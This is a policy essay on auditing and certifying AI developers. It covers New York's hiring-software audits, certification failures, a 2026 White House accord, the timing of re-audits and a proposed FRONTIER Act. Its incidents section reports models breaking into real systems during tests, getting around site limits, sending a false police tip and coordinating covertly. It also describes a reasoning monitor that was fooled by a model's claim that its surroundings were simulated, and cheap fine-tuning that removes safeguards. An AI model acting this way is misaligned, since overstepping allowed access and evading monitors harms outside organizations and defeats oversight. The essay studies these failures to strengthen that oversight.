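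Auditors need much longer to learn how an AI developer works than to learn where to take pollution samples at a factory. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need a long time to learn about the firm. An appointment of several years that the developer could not end early would keep most of the benefit of assigning auditors instead of letting developers choose them.

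### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that relies heavily on software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor compare pass rates by sex and race every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets fines of up to $1,500 for each later violation and counts every day of unlawful use as a new one.

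Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in autumn 2023, as a determined applicant might, and found that only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. A year later, a public tracker listed 25 companies with posted audits, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

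Wright and colleagues show that nobody outside the companies can tell how many employers were breaking the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same product and only one would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether its use is covered, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said that the law did not apply to them.

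The published audits had suspiciously good results. Only nine of the 386 ratios they reported were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit business said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail that test. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

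Employers have good reason to hide a bad result. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so a low ratio is not in itself a violation, but posting one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that ignoring the law costs at most $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit can cost far more. If 40 of 100 audited tools failed the four-fifths test, and employers posted every pass but only one failure in ten, the public would see 64 audits, 94 per cent of them passes, even with honest auditors. In Gujarat, the audit report at least went to the regulator as well as the plant.

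Most employers rent their software, and neither they nor the auditors they hire can usually examine the vendor's model or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor competing on price will be inclined to choose the least expensive option in each case.

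The city also did little checking. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 possible ones. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the department relied on complaints, yet 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The department's reviewers had not used their own workbook for such cases or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Some of the 17 may not be violations, but the department missed most of the possible problems that another agency found, even though this was a simple audit with published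 arithmetic and a short list of required contents.

### Two certificates that failed

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while it held a European certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. TÜV's inspectors checked PIP's quality system and files on visits they announced in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before they arrived. By the time French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, several hundred thousand women had the implants. In 2017 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers did not generally have to make surprise visits or test the implants themselves, unless something suggested that the product did not comply. EU law now requires certifiers to visit makers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years.

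PIP deceived its certifier, a problem that better pay or more independence would not have solved. Even an honest, well-qualified auditor can certify a fraud if it sees only what the client has prepared. A developer that knows which version of a model the auditor will test, and when, has a similar opportunity to deceive its auditor.

The weak point in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX was the regulator's reliance on Boeing's own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had long delegated much of the work to them. Late in the design, Boeing greatly increased how far a piece of flight software could push the aircraft's nose down, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. The FAA delegated partly because Boeing had more engineers who understood the aircraft.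 Governments will be tempted to delegate to AI developers for the same reason.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI of all kinds. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

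1. Internal controls to monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which oversees all this and hears from both the internal and the outside auditors.

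The accord creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

The deadlines came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim for the board committee to meet. The companies will write the standards themselves, and are to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Nobody has set a date for the auditors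 to finish.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, identified the main gap in November. The accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) gives the example of a firm that helps to design a developer's controls, accepts a narrow scope and then reports favourably on its own work. That developer would still have kept its commitment under the accord. The accord also doesn't require the auditor's report to be published or set a penalty for ignoring it.

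Even the auditor's task is unclear. Under the accord, the auditor is to assess whether the controls work, but according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An accountant could do much of the first job from records of who approved what, without running a model, but only the second job might reveal an ability that the developer had missed.

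Schellman sells accredited AI audits, as Desai's article discloses, and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. So would A-LIGN, another audit firm. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), A-LIGN's Patrick Sullivan asked for rules on auditors, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Strict entry rules could shut out small non-profits that know more about models than Schellman or A-LIGN. But the evidence from Gujarat supports Sullivan's concern about undercutting, since an auditor who skips the measurements can charge less when clients want only a favourable report.

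### The shortage of competent auditors

The six companies had 28 days from the announcement to hire an auditor. Desai points out that the job calls for two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while professional auditors know how to test a company's controls and weigh its evidence. Someone with one kind of expertise may lack the other. Europe's platform audits, done mostly by large accountancy firms, suggest what to expect if professional auditors dominate.

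The main American accountants' body and a company called AIUC have paired SOC 2, a widely used examination of a company's security controls, with a certificate based on quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This is a sensible product for a business choosing a customer-service agent, but it is very different from a month-long investigation of an unreleased frontier model.

Higher fees would attract some more auditors. In both years of the Gujarat trial, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, at almost twice the usual fee. But the trial drew on existing auditors who already knew how to take a water sample. The people who can find unexpected abilities in a frontier model are mostly people developers want to hire, which also creates a conflict of interest that rules about fees can't remove. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may not want to embarrass it. Requiring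 evaluators to wait before joining a developer would help, but it would also make the work less attractive to them.

Because there are so few large clients, an auditor would depend heavily on each one. If it worked equally for all six signatories, it would lose a sixth of its income by offending one. Any danger it didn't think of would also pass the audit at all six companies.

### Weakening the client's hold

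Licensing is the remedy with the most political support, and some of the 2026 bills would have governments license private assessors called independent verification organizations. Licensing can keep out unqualified assessors and lets the government revoke a licence, though Gujarat's regulator had that power too.

Having a public body assign the auditor goes further, because the developer then can't shop for a lenient one. The European Commission will pick its own experts under the AI Act. But a government may also want a favourable result, especially if it sees its developers as national champions. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the federal testing centre were informally reporting to an office of the White House, and that this had raised concerns about the centre's independence. Drawing lots from a published list of qualified auditors would leave less room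 for pressure from either the developer or the government.

A pooled audit fund would be cheap. Brundage and colleagues price an audit at the second of their four levels at $1 million or more. If each of the six signatories paid for one, and the fund also paid a second team to repeat two of them, the total would start at about $8 million a year. The fund could also pay for work that no single developer has much reason to commission, such as running identical tests on all six companies' models to see which failures they share. This may be the strongest reason to have a fund when the concern is correlated failures.

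Legal liability for false opinions would give auditors a reason to be careful, no matter who paid them. It works best when a court can later establish what a careful auditor would have found. PIP's certifier had to answer for its work in the French courts more than a decade after the fraud came to light. It is harder to prove negligence in an opinion that a model shows no sign of dangerous abilities, since a careful team might have missed them too. Heavy liability could also make auditors say less. Auditors of the big platforms may already have withheld their opinions on systemic risk for fear of being contradicted, and a small firm facing a billion-dollar claim would do the same or refuse the job. Making auditors liable only for claiming to have done work they had not done would avoid most of these problems.

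Financial auditors also have their own work inspected. American accountancy firms used to review one another, and in the winter of 2001–02, as the energy company Enron collapsed, Deloitte gave a favourable review to Arthur Andersen, the firm that had audited Enron's accounts. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine them. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46 per cent of the audits it examined. Inspectors choose some audits because they are riskier, so the share across all audits is probably lower, but without the inspections few investors would know that the problem was so common.

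Companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors, but the 2002 reform moved the choice from managers to a committee of independent directors. The White House accord already calls for such a committee. Without waiting for Congress, the six companies could let that committee hire the AI auditor for a fixed term of several years.

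## Keeping findings valid after release

Even an independent auditor with a long contract examines particular versions of a model on particular dates. Suppose a developer has an audit every year and updates its model every six weeks. On average, the latest audit is six months old, and the developer has released about four versions since (26 weeks divided by six). Just before the next audit, it has released eight. If the auditor also takes three months to report, the latest published findings are nine months old on average, and the developer has released six or seven versions since the audit.

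Six weeks is a realistic interval between model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex eight weeks later, and GPT-5.4 four weeks after that. Anthropic was still testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. By 9 September, when it published its assessment of the year's cybersecurity incidents, it had released that model and at least four more (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1), roughly one every seven weeks.

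### How the same model can become more dangerous

A model's risks can change even when its version number doesn't. The safety argument for the résumé-screening model depended on the model running on a closed network and giving only a number from 1 to 100. If the vendor later lets it look up applicants' websites, its parameters stay the same, but it can now send requests to outside computers, so the argument no longer holds.

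Users can also use more computing power on each problem. Suppose a model finds a working attack on some system in 2 per cent of attempts, and the attacker can tell when it has succeeded. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If the price of using the model falls to a hundredth, 100 attempts cost what one used to. The auditor's figure of 2 per cent is still correct for each attempt, but it is no longer a good measure of the danger.

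Customers who fine-tune a model may weaken its safeguards, sometimes by accident. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less.

An auditor who tests one copy of an agent at a time may miss what agents do in groups. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models used an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge before they broke into Hugging Face. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), argues that personal agents connected through email and shared documents would have everything a computer worm needs to spread.

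### Models that anyone can download

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add a filter within hours. Once it has published the weights (the model's parameters), it can't do either to other people's copies, because anyone can save the file, run it offline and pass it on. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved, but within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already saved.

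Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't correct a mistake by recalling it, as a car maker can with a faulty car. Recalls work because car owners usually want the repair, but someone who is misusing a model wants to keep the fault. People who download a model can also train its refusals away, as Simon Lermen and colleagues did in 2023 to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, for less than $200. An auditor should therefore test a downloadable model with its refusals removed, and leave a generous margin for the tools and training people will add in later years.

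Downloadable models do have an advantage for certification, because a user can calculate the file's digital fingerprint and confirm that it is the file the auditor examined. Customers of a hosted model usually have to take the developer's word for it. Outside researchers can also keep examining a downloadable model without asking permission.

### When to audit again

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The definition works fairly well for a résumé screener, but a general assistant's purpose is so broad that hardly any update would change it.

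Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This threshold is easy to check, but it would miss the fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of faulty code that made GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated subjects. Anthropic's 2024 safety framework required a full new assessment when a model passed a computing threshold or had accumulated six months of fine-tuning. The time limit is crude, but it catches a series of small changes.

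Whatever measure it uses, the developer should compare each new version with the last one an auditor examined. Suppose a new audit is required only when a dangerous skill improves by at least 5 per cent, and each update improves it by 4 per cent. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, nine updates raise the skill by 42 per cent without triggering an audit.

A more promising approach is to state in the certificate what would make it lapse. The auditor would list the conditions on which the conclusion depends, such as the model version, the tools it can use, the computing power allowed per answer and the fine-tuning open to customers, and the certificate would lapse if any of these changed. It should also lapse if somebody discovers a serious ability that the audit missed, even if the model hasn't changed. Otherwise, the developer of the model that can plan an attack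 on transformers could keep its certificate after that ability was discovered.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize some updates to medical software in advance. Under a 2022 law, a software maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what the risks are. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For example, a company might plan to retrain stroke-detection software on images from a new make of scanner, and promise to release the update only if it still finds 95 per cent of the strokes in a fixed test set.

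AI developers could use such plans for routine work like adding languages or correcting needless refusals, which would leave scarce auditors more time for bigger changes. The plans suit a new, larger model much less well, because nobody can list in advance what it will be able to do. For such a model, a plan could at most set a range of expected test scores and require an audit if the model exceeds it.

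AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents that accompanies SOC 2, lasts a year, but the holder has to repeat the technical tests at least every three months. If an agent were updated every six weeks, its latest test would be about one version behind on average, instead of four with annual testing. More frequent testing helps catch known faults that an update might bring back, such as leaking customers' data, but it does little to find abilities the tests don't cover.

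### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several developers discovered, often months late, that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet during its tests, and a similar error affected Meta's test. The testing company Irregular was involved at Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Willison reports that it was also involved in incidents at OpenAI. The error in Anthropic's tests was therefore part of a correlated failure across competing developers.

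Two other groups of incidents did not involve this error. In the first, Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the second, Claude misused real websites during evaluations and internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which it submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, or got around limits on what it could open. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the break-ins and judged their real-world impact minimal.

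| Model | What it did | When | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (early Opus 4.6) | Broke into real systems during a test | January | August, when Anthropic's staff were gathering records for METR |
| Claude (three other models) | Broke into three organizations' systems during tests | April onwards | 24 July, in Anthropic's own review |
| Gemini | Broke into three companies' systems during tests | May | September, when Google confirmed it |
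| Muse Spark 1.1 | Broke into one company's systems during a test | By early August | 5 August, when Meta confirmed it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Took unsanctioned actions online in a British government test | By early August | 4 August, when the testers reported it |
| Claude | Submitted 20 US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September, when Anthropic found them |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sent police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 7 October, when Anthropic told the police |

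Anthropic has been more open about its incidents than Meta. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) contains a timeline and an account of each break-in. Meta confirmed its incident, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and promised a full retrospective. But Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's first statement brief and vague.

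Most of the victims did not notice. Anthropic could reach two of the three organizations in its July disclosure, and neither had detected the break-in. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that the police learned of the false tip when Anthropic notified them, 81 days after Claude sent it.

Ordinary defences still limited some of the damage, without anyone knowing that an AI was responsible. When Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers install from, the library's security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. The police website's records had marked the false tip as spam (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026), and the State Department processed none of the visa applications (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches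 spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own transcripts on 23 July and by the next day had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. The records had been available all along, so most of the delay in finding the break-ins came before the search began.

### Whether an audit could have caught them

Anthropic's break-ins happened during routine pre-release tests. An auditor who checked the test set-up beforehand could have found the open internet connection in minutes by trying to get online from inside it. Reading the results at the end would have been too late. Audits handle known properties like this well, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

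The models' bad judgement would have been harder to find in advance. Anthropic concluded in September that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had seen milder versions of the same behaviour, but it had never tested a model with a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

When Anthropic later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. At that rate, three runs would have had a 99 per cent chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.2³). Testers had missed it because nobody had thought to create the situation in which it occurred. Newer models did the same in about 30 per cent of runs, but only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

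An auditor would have had to look even further ahead to foresee the false murder tip before release. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. Nine months later, it asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on a police site. An auditor in 2025 might have found that the model tended to submit forms it shouldn't, but could hardly have predicted this use.

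Anthropic's first findings about the break-ins also went out of date quickly. On 30 July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was reassured that its most recent model had stopped after identifying its target as real. Six weeks later, it also blamed the models' recklessness and biased reasoning. By then it had rerun the recent model from various points in the record, and in most reruns the model kept attacking. The model may have stopped the first time by luck, which is a good reason to distrust any finding based on a single run.

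### Reporting near misses

Aviation has a system for learning from incidents. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976, the government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers and others report near misses in confidence. NASA runs the system and removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

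The case of Irregular's clients is similar. If someone had noticed Claude's break-in in January and warned the other developers, they could have checked their own test set-ups months before the Gemini incidents in May. But pilots usually know when they have nearly hit a mountain, and the developers had not read their own transcripts. A reporting system for AI therefore needs to require developers to look for incidents as well as report them. Confidentiality would also be harder to offer, because there are so few frontier developers that removing the name from a report doesn't hide much.

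Reporting deadlines like those in the American state laws don't require developers to look for incidents. If the deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident, they would not have shortened the seven months that the January break-in went unnoticed, and they give developers some reason not to search too hard. California's definition of a critical safety incident probably excludes the break-ins, because it mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A useful definition of a near miss would include any case in which a model reached a system it was not supposed to access, whether or not anyone was hurt.

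US policymakers have moved towards compulsory reporting but have given little detail. In August, a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. On 9 October, after learning of the visa applications, the White House's AI task force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and said this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the task force did not explain how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be. The FRONTIER Act would write reporting triggers into federal law.

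Public databases can't fill the gap, because they depend on information that is already public. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary that appeared the day after Meta confirmed the break-in. It is useful for counting and comparing known cases, but no one could have learned from it about Irregular's tests in the spring.

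### Monitoring or certification

Some people conclude from cases like these that monitoring matters more than certification. Users try far more things with a model than any auditor can, and a developer that monitors use can respond to dangers nobody had predicted. Anthropic seems to have moved in this direction. The changes it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) include real-time monitoring, reviews of past transcripts and stricter practices for outside testers. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic.

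Monitoring can also miss problems. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the break-ins, the new ones that can block a model in real time caught the behaviour reliably. But another set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's reasoning included an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted it. Volume is another problem. If people use a model 100 million times a day and a monitor flags one in 1,000 harmless uses, it produces about 100,000 false alarms daily. Reviewing them at one a minute would take more than 200 people working full-time. Developers can have another model review them first, as Anthropic did with its old transcripts, but that model may accept the same bad arguments.

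The main objection is that some harms can't be undone after they are discovered. An employer that learns its software misread two-column résumés can reread them and apologize. But if a saboteur uses a model to wreck a region's largest transformers, even a perfect record of the conversation won't restore power. Monitoring helps in such a case only if it is fast enough to stop the attack, and nobody can monitor a model downloaded to a stranger's computer.

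The balance between testing before release and monitoring afterward depends on how bad the first failure could be and whether anyone could reverse it. For slanted answers or unfair rejections, good monitoring is probably worth more than another certificate. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or if the developer plans to publish its weights, most of the checking has to happen before release, despite the weaknesses of tests at that stage.

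Releasing a model gradually limits the damage it can do while the developer learns how it behaves in use. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in ten million uses, and would get 100 million uses a day if everyone had access. Full release would then lead to about ten harmful cases a day. If the developer gives access to only 1 per cent of users, it can expect one case every ten days, and has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one within a month. This works only if the developer's monitors recognize the case and the first users resemble the later ones, and an attacker who knows about the gradual release can wait until everyone has access.

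## What a federal framework would have to specify

No US federal law requires a frontier developer to release a model gradually, monitor how people use it or let an outsider examine it. The most detailed proposal to change this is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Its 74 pages cover nearly every part of an audit regime, including who must hire an auditor and what happens when the auditor finds something alarming.

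Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill. In June 2026 they had published a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) also covered workers, cybersecurity and research. The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry, civil-society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of its frontier AI provisions as a separate bill. Two more members from each party joined them, according to the Office of Rep.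 Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

Progress since then has been slow. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on 23 July. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

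### Which developers the bill covers

The July bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the ones below it.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
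| Large frontier developer | One that also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | One with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion in the past three years | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which reports at least every six months |

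A developer has to exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold to move up a tier. Suppose a laboratory raised $5 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing. With almost no revenue, it would not need a framework or an auditor. If it used its models only internally, it would not have to publish reports on them either, although it would still have to report critical safety incidents. This gap matters because outsiders would know very little about such a laboratory's models.

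A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. One argument for this limit is that it stops a regulator from extending its own reach to small companies. But training keeps getting more efficient. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years. A smaller developer could then build a model with the same dangerous ability without having any duties under the bill. The Under Secretary must consider such efficiency gains when setting the thresholds, but they are mostly a reason to lower the computing threshold, which the bill does not allow.

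A statute could avoid this by letting the regulator apply its rules to a particular model below the threshold once there is evidence that the model is dangerous. The European Commission already has this power, and its scientific panel can prompt the Commission to use it.

Companies that only use AI have no duties under the bill. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted the same about the June draft. The ten employers who all rely on one hiring model would therefore not have to disclose this to anyone.

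### Which harms count

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the three state laws do, as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three listed things, such as helping with a weapon. The bill adds "cyber" weapons, which it does not define, to the usual list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

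This addition might cover the model that can plan an attack on a region's transformers, at least if the saboteur would cause the faults by hacking. But the attack might not meet the damage threshold. If a large transformer costs $5 million, wrecking a hundred of them does $500 million in damage, half the required amount. Months without electricity would cost far more, but much of that would be lost production, which may not count as damage to property. Whether the attack qualified could then depend on how many people it killed or seriously injured.

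Whether the definition covers risks from emergent capabilities depends largely on how courts would read "foreseeable". A strict reading would exclude the risk from any ability that nobody predicted. On a broader reading, a developer only has to foresee the general kind of harm. American courts often read it broadly in negligence cases, where a defendant can be liable for a foreseeable type of injury even if it came about in an odd way. A judge might reasonably hold that everyone knows general-purpose models may turn out to be good at cyberattacks, even if nobody predicted that a particular model would be.

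The drafters evidently wanted to cover some unforeseen risks, because elsewhere they require an IVO to report when "emergent model capabilities" overturn its earlier findings. But they should not leave a judge to decide whether the law covers them. Foreseeability is a sensible condition for fining a developer, since it would be unfair to punish a company for missing what nobody could have known. It makes much less sense as a limit on what an assessor examines or when the government may step in. Congress could keep the foreseeability condition for penalties and remove it from the definition.

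The words "a single incident" exclude diffuse harm more clearly. If criminals used a model to cheat a million people out of $1,200 each, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a court could well treat it as a million separate frauds. Correlated failures may also fall outside the definition. If a shared model recommended a wrong dose and one patient died at each of 60 hospitals, the developer could argue that these were 60 incidents. Even if that argument failed, the deaths might be excluded because giving bad medical advice is not one of the things listed.

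Congress may have good reasons to deal with such harms separately. An assessor who checks for biological weapons may know little about hospitals, and a broader bill is harder to pass. But another law would then have to cover those harms, and the FRONTIER Act does not provide for one.

### The auditor and the licensed verifier

The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois and mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though the developer may require the auditor to work on the premises and take no notes away. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the bill does not prevent it from switching to a more agreeable one the next year.

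The IVO's job is harder because it must judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold a bad result the way some New York employers did. If federal or participating state officials think a redaction in the public version is too broad, they can have the Under Secretary review it against the full text. Readers of METR's reviews of Anthropic had no such outside check on redactions. IVOs must also examine risks from models that a developer uses only internally.

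An IVO must report at least every six months, and within seven days of determining that a new ability has invalidated an earlier finding. But a developer that releases a version every six weeks would release about four between regular reports, none of which would need the IVO's prior approval. The bill also doesn't specify how hard an IVO must search for abilities nobody has listed. The Under Secretary could set a minimum amount of open-ended testing in the rules for assessments.

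To license an IVO, the Under Secretary must find that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of safety. Nobody can guarantee that with current tests, so an Under Secretary who applied the standard strictly would license no one. The duty to retain an IVO starts a year after the first suitable IVO is licensed, so it would never begin. In practice, the Under Secretary would probably interpret the standard loosely.

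The bill lists six findings that would force the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It breaks its other duties under the Act.

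The fourth finding is strict because an IVO can defend itself only by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to carry it out. Even a careful IVO might lose its licence for missing an unexpected ability, which gives IVOs a strong reason to search for them. This strictness might also make the Under Secretary reluctant to act, since revoking the licence of an IVO that assessed four of the largest developers would leave all four without an assessor.

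Lawsuits would be much less of a threat to IVOs. Under the bill, a licensed IVO is immune from claims over a catastrophe unless someone died or was seriously injured and the plaintiff proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its legal duties has not committed willful misconduct. This immunity would keep small firms from refusing the work for fear of ruin. However, the bill sets no fine for an IVO that knowingly misrepresents its findings, so the main punishment would be losing its licence.

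The developer also chooses its IVO. The Under Secretary would set conflict-of-interest rules later and could order a repeat assessment to check an IVO's findings. These repeat assessments resemble the back-checks in the Gujarat trial, but the bill does not require a minimum number or fund them. It also has no system for assigning IVOs at random or paying them from a common fund.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

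An IVO would have to decide whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If *B* is the expected benefit, *H* the harm from a catastrophe and *p* its probability, and the assessor simply compares expected values, a model passes when

*B* > *p* × *H*

Suppose a model is expected to bring $40 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe in question would cost $1 trillion. The break-even probability is 40/1,000, or 4 per cent. A model with a 3 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe passes, because its expected harm of $30 billion is less than its expected benefits.

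| Expected benefit | Harm of $100 billion | Harm of $1 trillion | Harm of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| $40 billion | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
| $400 billion | Always passes | 40% | 4% |

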